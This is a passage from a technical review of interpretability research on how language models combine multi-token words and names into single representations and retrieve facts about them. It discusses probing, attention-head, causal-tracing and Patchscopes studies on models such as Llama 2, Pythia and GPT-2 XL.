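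Something similar may happen at the end of a word. A vector that identifies "patrolling" also determines its tokens, since the tokenizer always splits the word in the same way. But to get from the word to *rolling*, a probe would have to know how that particular word splits. Feucht and colleagues report that the typical test sequence never occurred in the probes' training text. They use this to rule out a training imbalance, but it also means the probes had little chance to learn how those words split. On this reading, a code for the whole word replaces a general code that marks *rolling* in the same way wherever it occurs, and the tokens can then be recovered only by knowing how the word splits.

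The model can still recover a word's tokens from its last-token vector. When Kaplan and colleagues inserted these vectors into a new prompt, Llama 2 correctly wrote out most naturally multi-token words, token by token. It did so best with vectors from layers 5 to 7, well into the range of layers where the probes fail.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that different prompts never produce the same internal vector in a model. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) restates the result as holding under certain conditions, all of which GPT-2 meets, and adds that the hard part is recovering the prompt from a vector efficiently. If the result applies to Llama, then strictly speaking the model erases nothing. But two vectors may differ only in the eighth decimal place, and a difference that small may be useless to later layers. The result therefore leaves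 open how much of the information later layers can use.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the current token in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models built to compare texts. The probes' accuracy started high in the first layers, fell to its lowest in roughly the middle half of the network, then partly recovered before falling again near the end. The researchers call the middle stretch "transient re-encoding".

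The current token's identity enters the model only at that token's position, and the causal mask keeps it from every earlier position, so later layers can't retrieve it from anywhere else. If a probe can identify the token at layer 25, the vector at layer 15 must have contained the information, even though a linear probe couldn't find it there. Earlier positions may encode a prediction of the token that a later layer could use, which would explain some of the recovery for predictable tokens but not for surprising ones. Rizwan and colleagues tested all tokens together, so their result doesn't establish that token information also recovers at the ends of words.

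Linear probes show the same limits in studies of spelling. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, asked four models to spell single tokens letter by letter. Llama 3 8B got 94.4% of them entirely right, while Amber, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, got 58.9%. A linear classifier couldn't extract the letters from the token embeddings, but a small nonlinear network partly could. The network identified the first letter in over 80% of cases for three of the four models and did worse with each later letter.

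They then applied the nonlinear probe to every layer, at the position where the model had to produce the next letter. In most of the models, accuracy was fairly good in early layers, dipped in the middle and then rose steeply at what they call a "breakthrough" layer, which in Llama 3 comes a little before the halfway point. The probed vectors come from positions after the word, where attention can fetch information from the word's own position in any layer. The experiment therefore shows that a dip at one position needn't stop the model from spelling the word correctly. They excluded multi-token words because the model could read some of their letters directly from how the words are split into tokens.

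### Separate routes for copying tokens and words

If a model had really lost the tokens of a word, it should have trouble repeating the word exactly. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Pythia copy text, using versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found two sets of attention heads that divide the work in much the same way as the probes suggest.

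To find heads that copy whole words, Feucht and colleagues gave the model a list of random tokens followed by a multi-token name, then began to repeat the list. They took each head's output from the point just before the name was due and copied it into a run with an unrelated first half. If this raised the probability of the name's *second* token, the head was presumably carrying the whole name, since the name did not appear in the second run. The same procedure with random tokens in place of a name had at most a third of the effect. Heads that score highly, which they call *concept induction heads*, read mainly from the last token of the word they are about to copy. *Token induction heads* read from the next single token instead. When the model is about to copy *window|p|ane*, concept induction heads read from *ane* and token induction heads read from *window*.

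To test what each set of heads does, Feucht and colleagues replaced its outputs with their averages on other text and ran the model on lists of ten words. Without the concept heads, Llama 2 got worse at translating words and at finding synonyms and antonyms, but it still copied verbatim. Without the token heads, it translated as well as before but could no longer copy nonsense. It could still copy English words after either removal, since either set of heads can handle them. The two sets' roles were less clearly separated in Pythia.

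With its 32 strongest token heads disabled, Llama 2 paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy, changing "My comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama 3, given a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line version. So the concept heads convey a passage's meaning, and the exact wording depends on the token heads. The concept heads' outputs also work across languages. When Feucht and colleagues copied those outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese one, Llama 2 answered with the Chinese word for "child".

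This is consistent with erasure if the end of a word holds a concept and the token route reads from other positions, but the token route sometimes needs the end of the word too. To copy the final piece of *w|ax|wing*, a token induction head has to find the position right after *ax* and copy the token there. That position is the last token of the word, where probe accuracy drops for both the previous token and the current one. Either the head reads a form of the information that the probes miss, or another mechanism supplies the last piece. The removal experiments don't settle which is true. Random tokens form no words, so there should be little to erase, and on the word lists Feucht and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer. Scoring the *last* token with the concept heads removed would test whether the token route can copy it.

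A further study suggests that the heads do read something the probes miss. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took last-token vectors from Llama 2 and multiplied them by the summed value and output matrices of the 80 strongest heads of one kind:

$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

This picks out the information those heads would normally pass on. With the concept heads' matrices, sums such as *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* = *Beijing* gave the right answer in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for the raw vectors. The token heads' matrices worked better for sums that change a word's spelling, such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*. The vector therefore still contains information about the word's written form, in directions that the token heads use. However, the word lists mix single-token and multi-token words, and a vector could encode that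 a word ends in "ing" without encoding which tokens make it up.

Evidence from a newer model supports the same conclusion for names. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B questions such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" for 100 names, half of them one token long and half two. They let the model attend to the name only within a window of 8 to 12 of its 36 layers. The model often produced the name when the window was in the second half of the network, but never when it was in the first half. The best of the wider late windows came close to full recovery. The vectors at a name's own tokens must therefore still identify the person long after layer 10.

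It is less certain whether they still give the exact tokens. He and colleagues next stopped the words between the name and the answer from attending to the name, while the answer position could still attend to it directly. Almost half of the answers then referred to the right person with the wrong tokens, such as "George" for "Orwell". Letting the words in between attend to the name in two layers made exact copying much more frequent in the two prompts tested. These words seem to affect how strongly later positions attend to the name, and mostly don't store it themselves. This isn't a direct test of erasure, since half of the names are single tokens and need no assembly. But it suggests that in Qwen3, too, it is easier to recover who a name refers to than the exact form of the name in the prompt.

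## Names and phrases of several words

"Michael Jordan" and "Eiffel Tower" differ from *po|or* in two ways. First, their parts have meaning on their own. *Michael* is a complete name that occurs before thousands of surnames, and *Tower* correctly describes the Eiffel Tower, whereas *po* means nothing by itself. Second, the whole name is associated with specific facts. *Michael Jordan* implies basketball, although neither word does alone.

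To some extent, models assemble names of several words the same way they assemble split words, but MLPs in roughly the same layers also add facts about the person or thing named.

Joining a name's tokens is easy to confuse with retrieving facts about the person. *Joining* produces a vector that distinguishes Michael Jordan from Michael Smith and Keith Jordan. *Retrieving* adds information that the tokens don't contain, such as Michael Jordan's sport. A model can join the tokens of a name even if it has stored no facts about the person, and it can sometimes predict a fact from a rare surname without joining any tokens. Many experiments on names measure only whether the model gives the right fact, which usually depends on both steps.

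### Tracing a fact to the end of a name

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the vectors that matter when GPT-2 XL completes a statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, *causal tracing*, compares three runs:

1. In a normal run, the model predicts "Seattle".
2. In a corrupted run, random noise added to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens usually makes the model get the answer wrong.
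3. In a third run with the same noise, the experimenters restore one vector, at one position and layer, to its value from the normal run.

If the right answer becomes more likely again, the restored vector contained something that the answer depends on.

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the drop. Restoring MLP outputs at that position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues conclude that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored facts as the model processes the last token of the subject.

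However, the result doesn't separate recall from joining. Causal tracing closely resembles the patching experiments on split words, which also put a good vector at the last position while the earlier tokens remain wrong. In GPT-2 XL, those patches became largely effective between layers 7 and 17, depending on the word's length. Layer 15 is in that range, so the peak may partly mark where the name's tokens have been joined.

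Meng's group also restored early vectors while holding the later MLPs at the same position to their corrupted outputs. The early vectors then lost their effect, so the answer depends on how those MLPs process them. But MLPs are needed both to join tokens into a name and to recall facts about it, so this result doesn't show which of the two was blocked.

They then used the end of the name to change a fact. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they recorded one MLP's neuron activations at the name's last token and averaged them over short random texts ending in the name. They then changed the MLP's output matrix so that these activations produce a vector that leads the model to answer "Paris". On a standard test, such edits produced the intended answer 99.8% of the time. This shows that the activations at the last token can identify the name. It's weaker evidence about where the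 original fact is stored, because Hase and colleagues later found that editing other layers can also change a fact.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to four models that fill in masked tokens, and finds the same early site at the subject's last token, where MLPs matter most. Attention in such models normally runs in both directions, without a causal mask, so a name doesn't have to be assembled at its last token. Either something else favours that token, or some of these models inherited the arrangement from left-to-right models.

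### Facts added by early MLPs

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues examined what the vector at the end of a name contains. They used about 1,200 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and about as many for GPT-J. At each layer, they applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's list includes *NFL*, *quarterback* and *retired*. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's includes *Marvel*, *armor* and *Stark*.

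Their measure, the *attributes rate*, is the share of these 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. It rises through the layers to nearly 50% at the last token of the name, much higher than at other positions. Averaging the name's token embeddings gives a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so the model adds most of these associations as it runs. Geva and colleagues call this *subject enrichment*.

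To find out where the associations come from, they zeroed either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs at the last subject token in ten consecutive layers of GPT-2. Removing the early MLP outputs reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten MLPs is a heavy intervention that could damage the vector in other ways, but the difference from attention is large.

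That contrast is surprising if attention has to bring in *Joe* before the model can add facts about a quarterback. One likely reason is that GPT-2 XL gathers tokens slowly, so heads after the ten-layer gap can still read the rest of the name. The attributes rate could also be high without the whole name, because a last token such as *Republic* could suggest many words found in an article about the Roman Republic. A high rate is therefore evidence that the model has retrieved associations, but not that it has joined the whole name.

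The model still has to select the fact that completes the prompt. When Geva and colleagues stopped the prompt's final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 statements, the attention output at the final position ranked the answer first in at least one layer. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector at that point, so the attention heads do more than copy the subject's most prominent association.

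Enrichment matters for this last step. When the researchers gave later heads a subject vector from an early layer, the heads extracted the answer up to 50% less often. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models recall facts through several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the right answer. This finding is about retrieval and does not explain how the model joins the tokens.

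### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a single kind of fact in much more detail in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts led by Neel Nanda. They chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model predicted with a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with an example about the golfer Tiger Woods, so that the model would predict a sport without being biased towards any of the three.

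The mechanism they found has three parts:

1. Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 bring the athlete's earlier name tokens to the last one.
2. MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the result into a vector from which a linear readout can identify the sport.
3. Later heads at the end of the prompt read the sport from the last name token. The most important is head 20 in layer 16.

The team established this by replacing parts of the model with something simpler. They built the readout from the matrices of head 20 and the output vectors for the three sports, so it needed no training. Then they deleted the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards. In the table, "name only" marks results with both deletions.

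| What remains of the model | Athletes assigned the right sport |
|---|---|
| The whole model | 100% |
| Linear readout in place of layer 16 onwards | 98% |
| Name only, MLPs up to layer 15 | 94% |
| Name only, MLPs up to layer 6 | 85% |
| Name only, MLPs up to layer 6 without layer 1's MLP | 81% |

Guessing would get about a third right. Removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 severely reduced accuracy. So the heads gather the name in the first two layers, and the MLPs can do nearly all the rest without further attention. The first row shows 100% because of how the team chose the athletes, and they acknowledge that the selection may include some lucky guesses.

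For names of two tokens, they could simplify the first part further. They removed the MLP in layer 1 and fixed the attention weights, so that each head always gave the first name the same share of its attention. Leaving out normalization, the vector that enters layer 2 at the surname is then a plain sum:

$$x = \underbrace{e_s + m(e_s)}_{\text{surname}} + \underbrace{e_f A_0 + \big(e_f + m(e_f)\big) A_1}_{\text{first name}} + c$$

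Here *e<sub>s</sub>* and *e<sub>f</sub>* are the embeddings of the surname and the first name, and *c* is constant. The function *m* is the MLP in layer 0, which in Pythia depends only on the current token. The matrices *A*<sub>0</sub> and *A*<sub>1</sub> describe what the heads in layers 0 and 1 do to the first name. With this sum as input, the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 still identified the sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

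In this sum, *Michael* contributes the same vector whatever the surname is. The model has gathered both names but has not joined them, because

$$x(\text{Michael Jordan}) + x(\text{Tim Duncan}) = x(\text{Michael Duncan}) + x(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. Any linear score that is high for both of them must also be high for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, even if no athlete has either name. A probe trained on the sums identified the sport for only about half of the athletes it hadn't seen. Joining the parts of a name therefore requires the MLPs, as joining the parts of a split word seems to in Llama 2.

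### Whether Pythia joins a name before looking it up

The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 take in two separate names and output a sport, so together they must join the names and retrieve the sport. A Google DeepMind team tried to find out, at the level of individual neurons, whether these are separate steps.

They first considered a single step. A neuron could detect *Michael* and *Jordan* together, as the invented *po|or* neuron detects its two tokens, and directly add everything the model knows about him. Athletes would share these neurons, as compound words seem to. Three results count against this:

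- The MLPs depend on one another. Cutting the connections between them, especially those from layer 2, harmed the model's predictions. Neurons that worked straight from the tokens wouldn't need one another's output.
- Different facts depend on different neurons. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and removed each neuron in turn. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
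- The neurons that write the sport often receive a signal that already depends on the combination. The team measured this with the difference *I(a, b)*, which is zero when two tokens contribute independently. The neurons' own nonlinear step accounted for a median of only about 23% of the combined effect on the readout.

In the alternative, which the team calls "hash and lookup", early MLPs would turn each pair of names into a unique code, and later MLPs would look up the sport for that code. In its pure form, the code would contain no facts, so the accuracy of a probe for the sport should stay near its starting level until the lookup begins and then jump. Instead, accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a noticeable increase between layers 4 and 5. The early MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, whereas pure hashing should produce outputs of similar size for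 both.

Another test supports a weaker version. The team compared an MLP's average output for two athletes with its average for the same names with the surnames swapped. The two averages would be equal if each name contributed independently. On a scale where 0 means equal and 1 means as far apart as for unrelated names, most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7, but only 0.2 to 0.4 after the team shuffled their weights. Training had therefore made them better at combining tokens. The team found no significant change when they began with unknown names, which is some evidence that the model joins names even when it has no facts to retrieve. (It shows that the MLPs respond to the combination, not that later layers use it as a name.)

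They did find one neuron with a clear role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 activates more for baseball players than for other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.89, and removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly strengthens a baseball signal already present in its input. When they removed that signal, the neuron still separated baseball players from other athletes fairly well (AUROC 0.83), so it also uses other information about the name. It isn't specific to baseball, since it also activates on *External* in "External Links".

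The team judged that they had mostly failed to explain how the MLPs work at the level of neurons. There may be no simpler explanation, because no rule connects the name "Tim Duncan" to basketball. The model therefore has to memorize each athlete's sport, and it can spread those facts across about 50,000 neurons in any way that works.

The Google DeepMind team proposes instead to treat the early layers as a table that turns a name into a *multi-token embedding*. On this hypothesis, the vector at the end of a known name works like the embedding of a single token, and linear readouts can recover the name's attributes. The team also reports that putting "Mr" before "Michael Jordan" hardly changes the vector, which fits its finding that early layers depend mostly on nearby tokens. The hypothesis groups joining the tokens with retrieving the attributes and doesn't explain how either works. The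 detailed evidence for it comes from one kind of fact in one model.

### "Diana, Princess of Wales", layer by layer

In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced that readout method and used it to follow a name through the layers. They gave Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama, a prompt with a few names, each followed by a short description, and then a placeholder. They replaced the placeholder's vector with the vector at *Wales* from "Diana, Princess of Wales". The table gives the model's description for each layer, with layers numbered from one.

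| Layer | Description | Part of the name it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | a country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | a country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | a title of female sovereigns and queens consort | Princess of Wales, nobody in particular |
| 5 | the title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Princess of Wales, nobody in particular |
| 6 | Diana herself, with her dates and marriage | the whole name |

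The vector at the last token seems to incorporate the name from right to left. For "Alexander the Great", the readings similarly progress from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. Each intermediate reading is itself a familiar phrase, unlike most pieces of split words.

These descriptions are better evidence for joining than for retrieval. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge, the remaining layers can add facts to the vector once it is in the new prompt, so Diana's dates might come from the second run. But the vector from layer 6 must already have identified her, because the new prompt contained nothing else about her.

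They repeated the test with the 200 most and 200 least popular subjects in a set of questions, and compared the descriptions with Wikipedia's. The match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined. The decline may come from the method, since later words in the description can still attend to the placeholder's original vectors in the layers below the replacement. Rare subjects scored much lower throughout. This could be because the model doesn't join rare names, or because it joins them but has no information about the subjects.

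### Recovering a whole name from one vector

Having the model produce the name itself avoids that difficulty. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained one prompt vector per layer to make a model write out a name from only the vector at the name's last token. They tested Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models on names from news articles. The models reproduced up to 65% of the names exactly, and vectors from the middle layers worked best.

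For comparison, they trained new prompt vectors to recover arbitrary three-token sequences from the same texts:

| Phi-2 | Names | Arbitrary sequences |
|---|---|---|
| From the last token's vector alone | about 65% | 9% |
| With the original text available | 93% | 19% |

For names, Feucht and colleagues' linear probes show the reverse pattern, which makes sense if a representation of the whole name has replaced the information about its individual tokens.

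The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model can complete a familiar name from partial information but can't do the same for an arbitrary sequence. For example, a vector containing "tower" and "Paris" might be enough to produce "Eiffel Tower". Morand and colleagues found that a name's frequency in training text matters more than its number of tokens, which is consistent with the model either storing names or guessing them in this way. Frequent sequences that aren't names would make a better control.

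Morand and colleagues cautiously conclude from the gap between the two rows that the last token's vector generally doesn't contain the whole name as written, and that a model with access to the text can copy the rest. However, their strict exact-match score counts "New York City" as wrong for "NYC", and the wrong answers tend to be close in meaning to the correct ones.

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the model each sentence twice and takes a name's vector from the second copy, so that the vector can reflect the text that follows the name. This matters for names that several well-known people share, such as "Michael Jordan".

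### Recognizing a known name

Some models also represent whether they can recall facts about a name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this in Gemma 2 with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. The researchers collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

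They found directions that, at the last token of a name, are active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. The same directions work for all four kinds of name. In the 2-billion-parameter model, they best separate known from unknown names from around layer 9. When the name is presented as a Beatles song, the "known" direction responds to "Yellow Submarine" and the "unknown" direction to "Turquoise Submarine". The "unknown" direction also responds to "Michael Joordan", so one extra letter in a famous name can be enough to activate it.

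Both *Turquoise* and *Submarine* are ordinary words, so this response must depend on how they combine, which is evidence that the model joins the words. But Ferrando and colleagues sorted the names by whether the model could recall facts about them, and famous names also appear more often in text. The directions could therefore track either stored facts or familiarity with the sequence.

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it refuse a question about a well-known player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist.

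Ferrando and colleagues also used activation patching to study how Gemma 2 recalls facts. As in Pythia, early heads merge the name into its last token, and later heads read the requested fact from there. The "unknown" direction reduces those later heads' attention to the name, so it acts on retrieval, after the early heads have merged the tokens. Google DeepMind's team similarly found that the layer 1 MLP in Pythia contributes little to identifying an athlete's sport but seems to influence whether later heads attend to the name.

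None of this shows how well a model joins a name it doesn't recognize. To test that, one could swap the early attention outputs between two invented people who share a surname and check whether the model repeats the wrong first name. Since the model would have no facts about them to retrieve, any effect would have to come from joining the first name to the surname.
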